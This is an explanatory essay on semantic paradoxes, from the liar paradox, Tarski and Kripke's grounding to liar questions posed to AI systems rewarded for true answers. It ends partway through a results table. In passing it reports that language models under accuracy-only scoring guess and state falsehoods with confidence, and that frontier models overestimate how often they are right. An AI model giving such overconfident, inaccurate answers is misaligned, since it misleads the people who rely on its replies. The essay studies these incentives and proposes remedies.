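# Whether semantic paradox is a practical obstacle for AI systems rewarded for true answers

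## What a semantic paradox is, and how it reaches an AI rewarded for true answers

A semantic paradox is an argument that starts from plausible premises about truth, or a related notion such as definability, and ends in a contradiction. The best known is the liar paradox, which involves a sentence such as "This sentence is false". It is usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), and for most of its history it has been a subject for philosophers and logicians. It can also arise for AI systems, because some yes-or-no questions have the same structure as the liar sentence. An AI system rewarded for true answers has no good reply to "Will you answer no to this question?", because "yes" and "no" would both be false.

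### The liar and the rule for truth

The derivation needs one rule about truth. The Polish-American logician Alfred Tarski illustrated it in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944) with the sentence "snow is white", which is true if, and only if, snow is white. The quotation marks form a name for the sentence, which is then used without them to talk about snow. Any other sentence S should fit the same pattern: "S" is true exactly when S. Tarski counted a use of "true" as adequate only if it let a speaker assert every equivalence of this form. Logicians call the pattern the T-schema, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) breaks it into two inferences, *capture* (from S, conclude that "S" is true) and *release* (from the truth of "S", conclude S).

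Now let L be the sentence "L is not true".

If L is true, then by release we can assert L itself, which is the sentence "L is not true". So L is not true, which contradicts the assumption. If instead L is not true, that assumption is L itself, so by capture L is true, which is again a contradiction. L is either true or not true, so we get a contradiction either way. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including 1 + 1 = 3.

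If L were worded "L is false", one could reply that L is neither true nor false, and the argument would stall. That reply fails when L is worded "L is not true", because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, and that is L's entire content. The argument also doesn't need a sentence that mentions itself. In the encyclopedia's example, a brother and sister, Max and Agnes, make one claim each. Max says, "Agnes' claim is true," and Agnes says, "Max's claim is not true." It follows that Max's claim is true exactly when it is not true.

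Most people who first encounter the liar paradox either refuse to think about it or call the liar sentence meaningless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* considers both responses weak. Refusing to think about it doesn't explain what went wrong, and calling the sentence meaningless is ad hoc without some reason beyond wanting to be rid of the paradox. Tarski thought it dangerous to treat the paradox as a joke, because seemingly valid steps had led to a falsehood and some premise therefore had to be rejected. He saw two candidates. One was ordinary logic, which he was unwilling to change. The other was the assumption that a language may contain both names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them. He called such a language semantically closed and decided not to use one for scientific purposes.

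### Tarski's theorem

Tarski also used the liar paradox to prove that no consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic contains a formula that works as "is true" for all of the system's own sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sketches the proof in three steps.

1. Give every sentence of the system a number. Formulas about numbers can then do duty as formulas about sentences. Write ⌜S⌝ for the number of S.
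2. Use a result known as the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) there is a sentence D such that the system proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). D behaves like a sentence that attributes the property A to itself, although strictly the lemma delivers only an equivalence.
3. Suppose some formula Tr(x) obeyed the T-schema, so that the system proved Tr(⌜S⌝) ↔ S for every S. Apply the lemma to the formula "not Tr(x)". Out comes a sentence L with L ↔ not Tr(⌜L⌝). The T-schema gives Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Put together, they give Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ not Tr(⌜L⌝), and the system was inconsistent after all.

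The theorem still allows a precise definition of "true" for a formal language, provided that one gives it in a second, richer language, which Tarski called the metalanguage. English has no richer language outside it. In *Truth and Proof* (1969), Tarski describes everyday language as universal, able to expand to express whatever anyone needs to say, with its own word "true" and its own quotation marks. Anyone can therefore type a liar sentence into a system that takes questions in English.

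### A truth objective, and four ways for the facts to react

A *truth objective* is any training or scoring rule that rewards an AI for answers that match the facts, and the *answerer* is the AI system facing the question. For yes-or-no questions, the T-schema determines which answer is correct. If the question is whether p, then "yes" earns a reward of 1 if p and 0 otherwise, while "no" earns 1 if not p and 0 otherwise. This assumes a grader who knows all the facts and makes no mistakes. Real graders do make mistakes, but the difficulty here arises even with a perfect grader.

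For almost any question a person would think to ask, the facts are settled before the reply and the reply doesn't change them. Suppose instead that the facts can depend on the reply. A *reaction function* gives, for each possible answer, what will be true once that answer is announced. With two possible answers and two truth values, there are exactly four reaction functions.

| Reaction function | After "yes", p is | After "no", p is | Correct answers | Example |
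|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | true | true | yes | Is seven a prime number? |
| Always no | false | false | no | Is eight a prime number? |
| Same as the answer | true | false | yes, and also no | Will you answer yes to this question? |
| Opposite of the answer | false | true | none | Will you answer no to this question? |

An answer is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after the answerer has announced it. If we write "yes" and "true" as 1, "no" and "false" as 0, and the reaction function as f, an answer a is self-consistent exactly when f(a) = a. Mathematicians call such an answer a fixed point of f. The truth objective rewards every fixed point and no other answer.

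"Will you answer no to this question?" is a *liar question*, meaning that every available yes-or-no answer makes itself wrong. Here p is the proposition that the answerer will answer no. If it answers yes, p is false, so "yes" was wrong. If it answers no, p is true, so "no" was wrong. With 1 for yes or true and 0 for no or false, the truth value of p given answer a is f(a) = 1 − a. A correct answer would have to satisfy a = 1 − a, and neither 0 nor 1 does. One half does, which is why answers in the form of probabilities need separate treatment.

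The question "Will you answer yes to this question?" has the opposite problem, because both answers are correct. Answering yes makes p true, and answering no makes p false. Here f(a) = a, so both answers are fixed points and both earn full reward. In a *truth-teller question* like this one, the truth objective gives no reason to prefer either answer, so something else about the answerer must decide between them.

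A question can also mention its own answer without creating a paradox. If yes and no are the only possible replies to "Will you answer this question with yes or no?", the true answer is yes whichever reply is given. Its reaction function is therefore "always yes", and the answerer should say yes.

*A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) puts a liar question and a truth-teller question to three gods, one of whom always speaks truly, one always falsely and one at random. The liar question asks a god whether it will answer that very question with its own word for "no". The truthful god can't answer truthfully, and since the gods are infallible, its head explodes. The truth-teller question replaces "no" with "yes", and it makes the lying god's head explode because either answer would be true. The random god survives both questions because it doesn't have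 to answer truly or falsely. So whether a god can answer depends on the rule it must follow as well as on the wording of the question. A system rewarded for *false* answers would succeed on a liar question whatever it answered, and would always fail on a truth-teller question.

An answer can be an action as well as a spoken word. A puzzle on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) turns the liar paradox into a flowchart in which the reader must follow the arrow labelled with the right answer. The "no" arrow leads back to the start. If "no" is right once, it is right every time, and the reader never reaches the halt state. But then the right answer was "yes" all along. Nobody can carry out the procedure correctly.

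### A paradox of truth and a paradox of answering

The liar question and the liar paradox both reduce to the equation x = not-x, which neither truth value solves. But x stands for different things in the two cases, and much of the dispute about AI systems depends on that difference.

In the liar sentence, x is the truth value of a sentence. The equation comes from the T-schema, which was supposed to hold for every sentence, so when the equation has no solution, some belief about truth or logic is mistaken. Logicians have not agreed on which one. Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, argues that some meaningful sentences have no definite truth value. Suppose a function assigned "true" or "false" to every meaningful sentence, and consider the sentence "The function assigns 'false' to this sentence." Weaver takes this sentence to be plainly meaningful, yet either value leads to contradiction.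 Graham Priest and other dialetheists hold instead that the liar sentence is both true and false, and that a few contradictions are true. Saying that "This sentence is false" has no *settled* truth value is about as far as one can go without taking a side.

The liar question asks an AI system whether it will answer no. The proposition that it will answer no is about an event, as a weather forecast is, and doesn't contain the word "true". If the system answers yes, the proposition is false. Any bystander can say so, and a second AI system asked "Will the first system answer no?" could have earned full reward by saying no. Only the first system can't answer correctly, because giving its answer changes the fact it is trying to state. In the equation x = not-x, x is the system's answer, and the equation expresses the requirement that this answer be correct. Nothing guarantees that the requirement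 can be met, and failing to meet it doesn't produce a contradiction. It means that no answerer can give a correct yes or no to every yes-or-no question, which may be surprising but is consistent.

If an AI is asked "Is the sentence 'This sentence is false' true?", the grader has no correct answer to compare the reply with, so the reward is undefined unless the designers add a convention for such cases. If the AI is asked "Will you answer no to this question?", the grader can check the reply against what the AI did. The reward is then well defined, but yes and no are both wrong, so neither can earn more than zero.

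The liar sentence and the liar question also need different remedies. Moving all talk of truth into a metalanguage deals with the liar sentence but not the liar question, which does not mention truth. An answerer can escape the liar question by staying silent, but the liar sentence is paradoxical whether or not anyone replies to it.

Many questions go unanswered for more ordinary reasons. Nobody knows whether the number of grains of sand on a particular beach is even, but a guess does not change the number, and a correct guess would earn the reward. Undecidability is stranger, but it also leaves a correct answer to reward. For a consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, Kurt Gödel showed how to build a sentence G that F proves equivalent to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, F does not prove G, and so, in the standard construction, G is true. An AI that answered yes to G would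 be right, and a stronger system can prove G. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the liar's contradiction because a sentence can be true without being provable. Logicians also call a class of questions undecidable when no single algorithm can settle all of them. One example is the class of questions about whether an equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. Each equation still either has a solution or does not.

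Vagueness is a matter of words with blurred edges. Whether a man with three thousand hairs is bald may have no clear answer, but the blur comes from the word "bald", and his baldness does not depend on what anyone replies. (Priest argues that the paradoxes of vagueness share a deeper structure with the liar; other logicians dispute it.)

More facts resolve ignorance, stronger axioms prove the Gödel sentence, and a stipulated cut-off settles who is bald. The liar question differs from these cases because even an answerer that knew everything about the world, including its own workings, could not correctly answer yes or no.

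### Circles with no solution, two solutions or one

Circular reference by itself tells us very little about whether sentences are paradoxical, although it has looked like the cause of paradox so far. Three sentences are enough to show this. Let A be "B is true" and let B be "C is false". Whatever C is, A must have the same truth value as B, and B must have the opposite value to C. Three different choices of C give three different results.

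| Sentence C | Consistent assignments |
|---|---|
| "A is true" | none |
| "A is false" | two: A and B true with C false, or A and B false with C true |
| "A is false and B is true" | one: A and B true, C false |

With the first choice, C must match A, and therefore B, but B must be the opposite of C, so no assignment is consistent. With the second, C must be the opposite of A, which the other two sentences already require, so two assignments are consistent and there is no basis for choosing between them. The third choice comes from *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026). A and B always match, so "A is false and B is true" cannot hold. C is therefore false, which makes B true and A true. This is the only one of the eight possible assignments that works. Bae writes the condition as x = F(x), where x lists the truth values and F computes what each sentence requires, so a consistent assignment is a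 fixed point in the same sense as a self-consistent answer.

In a plain ring, where each sentence only calls the next one true or false, the number of times "false" occurs determines whether the ring is consistent. Each "false" flips the value once. An odd number gives every sentence the opposite of the value it started with, so no assignment is consistent, while an even number leaves two consistent assignments. Tarski's example is a book of a hundred pages with one sentence on each. Pages 1 to 99 each call the sentence on the following page true, and page 100 calls the sentence on page 1 false. "False" occurs once, an odd number, so the book is contradictory. A circle with exactly one consistent assignment, as in Bae's example, must include a compound sentence.

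That example also can't be checked by the natural method of settling one sentence and working outwards. Whether A is true depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on both A and B. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's term, none of the three is grounded. Language models tend to mistake this for paradox. Bae tested four open-weight models, none of them near the current frontier, on circular systems with exactly one consistent assignment and on near-copies in which constants replaced the references that closed the circle. The correct answer was the same in both versions, but the models called the circular one inconsistent 31 percentage points more often. They got 32% of the circular items right, compared with 72% of the near-copies.

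### Two views of what this means for an AI

On one view, liar questions are curiosities that people put to an AI system to amuse themselves or to trip it up, and a system that gives true answers to everything else loses nothing of value by failing on them. It can also avoid failing by declining to answer, since a refusal asserts neither yes nor no. Rewarding true answers then takes only one extra line in the scoring rule, and the paradox is a problem for the philosophy of language.

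On the other view, the problem comes from the reaction function "opposite of the answer" rather than the phrase "this question", and that function can appear in ordinarily worded questions. For example, a published forecast may lead people to act in ways that make it fail, two agents may each choose by predicting the other, or a system may have to judge whether its own answers are reliable. People who hold this view add that refusing in such cases leaves someone without an answer they needed, and that the world may react to the refusal too.

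## What refusing to answer protects, and what it leaves unsaid

The case for letting an AI system refuse liar questions rests on four premises.

1. People rarely ask paradoxical questions.
2. The system can recognise such a question when it gets one.
3. A refusal asserts neither yes nor no, so it asserts nothing false.
4. Refusing costs little.

If all four claims hold, a truth objective needs only an exception for refusals. The claims about rarity and recognition are empirical, and this section assumes them for now. The claim that a refusal asserts nothing false is nearly secure, though it depends on a convention about what counts as an answer. The claim about the downsides of refusing is harder to judge, because a refusal can leave a truth unsaid and can also reveal something the answerer meant to keep to itself. Training poses a further problem, because the most common way of scoring answers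 gives a system no reason to refuse.

### Yes, no and refuse

If a system refuses to answer "Will you answer no to this question?", someone can ask the harder question "Will you do anything other than answer yes to this question?" Refusing, staying silent, changing the subject and crashing all count as doing something other than answering yes. Philosophers call this kind of comeback revenge. A *revenge question* uses the proposed escape, here refusal, to recreate the difficulty.

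| Reply | "Will you answer no to this question?" | "Will you do anything other than answer yes to this question?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Wrong: it did not answer no | Wrong: it answered yes |
| No | Wrong: it did answer no | Wrong: it did something other than answer yes |
| Refuse | Nothing asserted; the truth is "no" | Nothing asserted; the truth is "yes" |

An answerer that refuses says nothing false in either column. This holds for the revenge question and for any cleverer one, because a reply that asserts nothing can't be false.

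But once the answerer has refused, each question has a correct answer, and any bystander can state it. The answerer can state it too if someone then asks, "Did you answer no to my last question?" It may have known the answer in advance, since a system that knows it always refuses liar questions knows it won't answer no. So a system may know the answer and refuse only because it can't express what it knows as a yes or no in reply to that question.

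To avoid leaving the truth unsaid, a designer might count every refusal as a tacit "no". That gives the right answer to the liar question, where the truth after a refusal is "no", but the wrong answer to the revenge question, where the truth is "yes". Counting every refusal as a tacit "yes" would get the revenge question right and the liar question wrong.

A system's explanation for refusing could also be mistaken for an answer. Suppose the system says, "I won't answer yes or no, because either would be wrong." This is true of both questions. It also implies that the system isn't answering no, which is what a "no" to the liar question would assert. If the grader therefore counts the explanation as a "no", the system has answered no and its statement was false. The simplest solution is to count only an explicit "yes" or "no" as an answer. The system can then explain its refusals in full.

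### The same objection against truth-value gaps

Logicians can refuse too, by saying that the liar sentence falls into a gap between true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kripke's account of such gaps, which is the most influential. It starts with a language in which the word "true" does not yet apply, or fail to apply, to any sentence. The sentence "Snow is white" doesn't mention truth, so the facts settle it and it goes on a list of truths. "'Snow is white' is true" can go on the list at the next stage, and so on. Falsehoods go on a second list. Eventually neither list grows any further, and the liar sentence L is on neither.

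The natural way to report this result is to say that L is not true, but that report *is* L, and adding it to the list of truths would bring the contradiction back. Anyone looking at the finished lists from outside can see that L is not among the truths, but no true sentence of the language states this. The encyclopedia calls this a central problem for gap theories, since they can't accurately state their own solution.

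Rewording the report doesn't help, because in the logics that these theories use, "L is neither true nor false" turns out to be equivalent to "L is both true and false". A defender of gaps may have to reject both claims, in which case rejecting a claim can't mean accepting its negation. This is very close to what an answerer does when it declines to say either yes or no. Gap theory was supposed to explain why refusing is the right response to the liar, but its defenders end up having to refuse too.

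Some logicians have tried giving the language more words for describing its own gaps. Hartry Field adds a series of "determinately" operators, so that one can say L is not determinately true. The obvious revenge sentence says of itself that it is not determinately true. Wintein (2011), in *On languages that contain their own ungroundedness predicate*, adds the word "ungrounded" to a Kripke-style language and proves that the language can then correctly classify all its own sentences as true, false or ungrounded, including ordinary liar sentences. The proof requires that no sentence use "ungrounded" to talk about itself.

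It is easy to see why some such condition is needed. Take "This sentence is ungrounded or it is false."

- If it is true, then it is ungrounded or false, and so not true.
- If it is false, then its second half is correct, which makes it true.
- If it is ungrounded, then its first half is correct, which again makes it true.

"Ungrounded or false" covers everything other than true, just as the revenge question covers everything other than answering yes, but the consequences are much milder for the answerer. Revenge leaves a gap theory with either a contradiction or a fact about its own language that the language can never state, whereas a refusing system is left with a fact that it can't state in one particular reply. Revenge is a good objection to the claim that refusal lets a system deal with every question, but a poor one to the more modest claim that refusal keeps the system from saying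 anything false.

Weaver instead applies the T-schema only to meaningful sentences, but doesn't conclude that the liar sentence is meaningless. If it were meaningless, it wouldn't be true, so we could assert that it isn't true. That assertion would be the liar sentence itself, and anything we can assert has a meaning, so the liar sentence is not meaningless. But if it is meaningful, the T-schema applies to it and we can prove that 0 = 1.

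In classical logic, "not meaningless" implies "meaningful", and the contradiction would follow. Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, in which refuting the denial of a claim does not prove the claim, so the contradiction does not follow. Weaver refuses to say whether the liar sentence is true, on the grounds that the question makes no sense until somebody has settled whether the sentence is meaningful. The axioms that support this refusal are provably consistent.

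An AI system could give Weaver's reason for refusing to say whether "This sentence is false" is true. But that reason doesn't work for the liar question, which can hardly be meaningless, since a bystander can answer it correctly.

### What a refusal can reveal

In the puzzle of the three gods, the questioner learns something even when a god can't answer. The logician George Boolos published the puzzle in 1996 as "the hardest logic puzzle ever". The questioner must identify the gods by asking three yes-or-no questions, but doesn't know which word in the gods' language means "yes" and which means "no".

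Two questions are enough to solve Boolos's original puzzle, in which the gods can be arranged in six ways. If each question had only two possible answers, two questions could separate at most four cases. Rabern and Rabern noticed that a god's exploding head is a third possible outcome, which raises the limit to nine.

They demonstrate this with an easier puzzle. Three gods called Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus all speak truly, and the task is to find out which is which. The questioner asks god A whether at least one of these is true: (1) A will answer no to this very question and B is Zephyr, or (2) B is Eurus.

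- If B is Eurus, the second alternative is true, and A says yes.
- If B is Aeolus, both alternatives are false, and A says no.
- If B is Zephyr, the second alternative drops out and what remains is "Will you answer no to this question?", so A's head explodes.

One question has identified B among three candidates, and in the third case it did so without getting an answer.

An AI system that refuses liar questions and answers everything else can leak information through its refusals. Suppose a company's assistant is told not to disclose whether a merger is going ahead, and it refuses when anyone asks directly. A user asks instead, "Is it true both that you will answer no to this question and that the merger is going ahead?" If there is no merger, the statement is false whatever the assistant does, so it can correctly answer "no". If there is a merger, the question reduces to a liar question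 and the assistant has to refuse. The assistant says nothing false in either case, but the user can tell whether the merger is going ahead by whether it refuses.

The assistant could protect the secret by refusing in both cases. A later version of the gods puzzle, by the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano, shows why this works. In his version the random god may also stay silent, so silence can come either from a god that can't answer or from the random god that happened not to. Wheeler and Barahona, in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions*, show that silence in reply to their own first question leaves four of the six arrangements open. A second question has only three possible outcomes, so it can't separate four cases. Wheeler and Barahona also argue that no first question avoids this problem, so this version takes three questions.

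A refusal reveals less when the system also refuses for other reasons, but each extra refusal withholds an answer it could have given truthfully. An assistant asked about a merger, for example, has to refuse even when there is no merger and "no" would be correct. It is reasonable to assume that refusing does little harm when the question is an idle puzzle. That assumption is less safe when someone can choose the question in order to learn from the refusal, or when people act on the refusal.

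### Whether a truth objective teaches refusal

So far we have assumed that the system refuses when it should. But a trained system does what its training rewarded. Under plain right-or-wrong scoring, refusing a liar question earns 0, the same as either answer, so training does not favour refusing.

A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" discourages models from refusing to answer ordinary questions, because a guess with any chance of being right scores more than 0 on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests reward guessing in this way, and that this is partly why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten influential benchmarks it reviews, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

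According to one formal result, abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong scoring. The proof assumes that at least one possible answer would score 1. A liar question breaks that assumption, so guessing and abstaining tie. The tie probably doesn't encourage refusal much in practice, because training doesn't fix a system's behaviour one question at a time. A system that lost points by refusing almost every practice question is likely to answer a liar question too.

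*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them and got 16.0% of all the questions right and 20.8% wrong. A leaderboard that counts correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, which gives an idea of how strong the pressure to answer is.

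The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The designer picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If c is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for giving it is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75 an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip; the 2026 paper has 3.) Here is what that does to four kinds of question.

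| | Ordinary question, 90% sure | Ordinary question, 60% sure | Liar question | Truth-teller question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, right-or-wrong scoring | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer, errors cost 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −3 | 1 |
| Refuse, either scoring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both yes and no are wrong answers to a liar question, so c is 0 even if the system picks between them by tossing a coin. Refusing scores 3 points more than answering, including on the revenge question. The system loses no points for the truth it leaves unsaid, since the rule scores only what it says. A question about the score itself is a harder case. A system trained this way should still answer a truth-teller question, since either answer scores higher than refusing.

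The penalty can be much smaller than 3. With t = 0.01, the penalty for an error is about a hundredth of a point. The system would then still guess whenever it had more than a 1% chance of being right, but it would refuse the liar question. So training a system to refuse liar questions needn't make it overly cautious about other questions. This is good evidence that a truth objective needs only a small amendment.

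A model can also get much of the benefit of refusing without a separate option to refuse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to give an answer along with a number for how likely it is to be correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. On a liar question, where "no" is marked incorrect, "no, with 90% confidence" earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 and "no, with 0% confidence" earns 0, so the model does best by stating 0% confidence in its answer.

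On ordinary questions, such a model still scores best on average by giving the answer most likely to be right, rather than a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence. An answer with probability c of being right, stated with confidence c, scores c − c(1 − c) = c² on average, which increases with c.

Real models respond to stated penalties, but not as much as they should. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues put the same 4,326 questions to four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and told them how the scoring treated errors and abstentions. The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, and each would have scored higher by refusing every question. They did this badly because they overestimated how likely their answers were to be correct.

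OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that some questions are inherently unanswerable but that models can avoid false answers by abstaining when uncertain. This advice doesn't fit a liar question well, because the system needn't be uncertain about anything. The 2026 experiment also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models, but it could easily fail on a liar question, since a system might say "no" both times and be wrong both times. Agreement between attempts is some evidence of knowledge only when the fact doesn't depend on the answer, as it does here. A penalty for errors makes refusing the best policy, but the system still has to recognize that neither answer can be right.

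## How often paradoxical questions arise, and whether they can be recognised

A system can refuse liar questions only if it can recognise them. A simple filter that looked for phrases such as "this question" or "this sentence" would catch most riddles, but ordinary remarks can also become paradoxical, and they are worded no differently from harmless ones.

### Nixon and Jones

The best-known case comes from *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975). Suppose Jones makes a single remark about Watergate, the scandal that led Richard Nixon to resign the US presidency in 1974. He says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false."

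Nothing is wrong with this remark, and the obvious way to check it is to count Nixon's true and false assertions. Suppose, for illustration, that there are eleven. Ten are about burglars, tapes and so on, and half of those are true. The eleventh is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true."

If Jones's remark is true, so is Nixon's eleventh assertion. Only five of Nixon's eleven assertions are then false, which is not most of them, so Jones's remark is false. If Jones's remark is false, so is Nixon's eleventh assertion. Six of the eleven are then false, so Jones's remark is true. Neither man mentioned his own words, and neither need have suspected a problem.

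The paradox disappears if just one of the other ten assertions changes its truth value.

| Falsehoods among Nixon's other ten assertions | Jones's remark | Nixon's eleventh assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Four | false | false |
| Five | no consistent value | no consistent value |
| Six | true | true |

If four of the other ten assertions are false, the eleventh can raise the total only to five out of eleven, and if six are false, they are already a majority. However many other assertions Nixon has made, the paradox arises only when one specific number of them are false.

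Jones uses the same words in every row of the table. Kripke concluded that it is hopeless to look for a feature of wording or meaning that separates the paradoxical sentences from the good ones. He thought that many, and probably most, ordinary statements about truth and falsity would become paradoxical if the facts were unfavourable enough.

Experts can miss such cases too. Kripke repeats a story that Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this the only falsehood Moore had ever uttered. But if everything else Moore said was true, his "no" was true exactly when it was false. An AI system can answer "no" to the same question more safely, because it has almost certainly made a mistake elsewhere, which makes the answer true.

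A sentence can also become paradoxical by accident because of where it appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Charles Parsons, in which someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that they are in room 101. Something similar could happen to an AI system that fills in a spreadsheet. Row 41 contains the question "Is the answer in row 40 'no'?", which is easy to answer. If someone then deletes a row higher up, the question moves to row 40 and becomes a liar question with its wording unchanged.

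### How rare is rare?

These examples make it more plausible that paradoxical questions are rare, because they show that although many statements could become paradoxical, the coincidences that make them so are uncommon. Jones and Nixon had to talk about each other, and the other assertions had to be split evenly between true and false. The spreadsheet question had to land on one particular row.

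That is an argument about coincidences, not a count of questions people have put to AI systems. Such a count would be hard to make, because a search of chat logs for "this sentence is false" would find the riddles but miss accidental cases like Jones's. To find those, a researcher would have to take every question about whether somebody was right and check what else the people involved had said. It is therefore safest to treat the rarity claim as plausible but unmeasured.

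A low rate might also be less reassuring than it seems. If one question in ten million were a liar question, a service that handled a billion questions would get a hundred of them. And if someone chooses questions to learn from the refusals, as in the merger example, the rate among ordinary users is irrelevant.

### Settling sentences in stages

If wording can't reveal a paradox, a system has to look at what a sentence depends on. To check Jones's remark, the system looks up Nixon's assertions. If some of those are about truth, it looks up whatever they are about, and so on. If this search ends in sentences that don't mention truth, and those sentences determine whether the original is true, the original is grounded.

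Kripke made the idea exact with the growing lists of truths and falsehoods described earlier. An "or" sentence is true as soon as one of its parts is on the list of truths, and an "and" sentence is false as soon as one of its parts is on the list of falsehoods. "Everything he says is false" becomes false as soon as one thing he says is on the list of truths, but becomes true only when everything he says is on the list of falsehoods. Once a sentence is on a list, it stays there. A sentence is grounded if it goes on either list at some stage.

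The following example, adapted from one of Kripke's, uses invented assertions attributed to Nixon and his former White House lawyer, John Dean.

| Speaker | Assertion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | "The break-in happened in June 1972." | true at stage 0 |
| Nixon | "There was no break-in." | false at stage 0 |
| Nixon | "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." | false at stage 1, because of Dean's remark about June |
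| Dean | "Everything Nixon says about Watergate is false." | true at stage 2, because both of Nixon's assertions are false |

Each man's sweeping claim covers the other's, which makes a circle, but every sentence is still grounded. Kripke used such a pair against Tarski's approach. If each sentence had a fixed level and could be about the truth of lower-level sentences only, at most one of these two claims could cover the other. In Kripke's construction, the facts determine a sentence's level, so Dean's sweeping claim ends up at stage 2 only because of what he and Nixon happen to have said.

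Without Dean's remark about June 1972, Nixon's denial of the break-in still goes on the list of falsehoods at stage 0, but the process then stops because the truth value of each sweeping claim depends on that of the other. Neither claim is grounded, but neither is paradoxical, since Dean's can consistently be true and Nixon's false, or the reverse.

Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical only if no consistent way of using "true" gives it a truth value. Some ungrounded sentences can consistently take only one value. For example, "Either this sentence or its negation is true" can consistently be true but not false, though Kripke's stages never assign it a value. So a system that can't settle a question in stages still has to check whether any consistent assignment of truth values works before it can classify the question as paradoxical.

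### Where checking everything is possible, and where it isn't

For a finite list of n sentences that refer only to one another and to known facts, a computer can both complete the stages and check every assignment of true and false. The stages end after at most n rounds, because every round before the last must settle at least one more sentence. There are then 2ⁿ assignments to check, which is 64 for six sentences, about a million for twenty, and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. Checking them one by one becomes slow at that size, but it always finishes.

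The computation is trivial in the case of Jones and Nixon, but an AI system might lack a complete record of what the two men said and which of their statements were true. Without that record, it can't tell which row of the table applies, however good it is at logic.

In arithmetic, by contrast, a single sentence can refer to infinitely many others. "0 = 0" is true at stage 0, "'0 = 0' is true" is true at stage 1, and so on without end. A sentence stating that every member of this series is true becomes true only after all the finite stages, so the construction must continue past them.

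No algorithm can decide which sentences of such a language are grounded. To see why, take any computer program and let A be the sentence "This program eventually halts", which we can express as a claim about numbers. Let L be the liar sentence, and consider "A or L".

- If the program halts, A is true. That is enough to make "A or L" true, so it is grounded.
- If the program never halts, A is false and everything depends on L. L never joins either list, so "A or L" is ungrounded.

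An algorithm for recognising grounded sentences would therefore determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The problem is much harder than the halting problem. Speranski (2017), in *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth*, credits John Burgess with showing that the set of sentences Kripke's construction makes true is Π¹₁-complete. Deciding membership is therefore as hard as deciding every claim of the form "for all sets of whole numbers, such and such holds", where "such and such" may say "all" or "some" of numbers but not of sets. Even a device that could answer every question of ordinary arithmetic, including every question about halting, could not decide membership. The same trick with "A or L" shows that recognising grounded sentences is no easier than recognising true ones. Burgess also studied other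 ways of interpreting a truth predicate added to arithmetic, and according to Kremer the sets of truths they produce range from about this complexity to well beyond it.

This rules out a perfect detector of paradox, but I would not — and a designer need not — read much more into it.

 

Programmers handle the halting problem by stopping a program that runs past a time limit. An AI system could likewise refuse any question it had not settled within a time limit, though it would then refuse some questions that have answers. But very few people ask about the truth of infinitely many sentences at once, so missing facts are likely to cause far more trouble in practice than undecidability.

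### Solvable circles that models call contradictory

Even when the list is short and complete, a language model may not check it properly. In the experiment described earlier, Bae found that models often take the circle itself as a sign of contradiction. The 56 solvable circular systems had four to six sentences each. One of them asks whether D is true, given these sentences:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "A is true or C is false, but not both."
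- C: "B is false and D is true."
- D: "C is true or A is true, or both."

A is just the statement that B is true, so A and B must have the same truth value. If C were false, B would be true exactly when A was false, which is a contradiction. So C is true. It follows that B is false, D is true and A is false, and the answer is yes.

Bae calls the near-copies without a circle *grounded twins*. In the twin of this example, A becomes "the constant FALSE", C becomes "TRUE and TRUE", and D becomes "C is true or FALSE". The answer is the same but takes only two rounds to reach.

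In the prompt, Bae listed four possible verdicts (true, false, underdetermined and inconsistent) and told the models to consider every assignment. "Inconsistent" was wrong for all 56 systems. Bae worded each system in two ways, one about true and false statements and one about registers that are on or off, so each column below covers 112 answers per model. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers set during training.

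| Model | Called circular system inconsistent | Called twin inconsistent | Circular system correct | Twin correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 17% | 71% |
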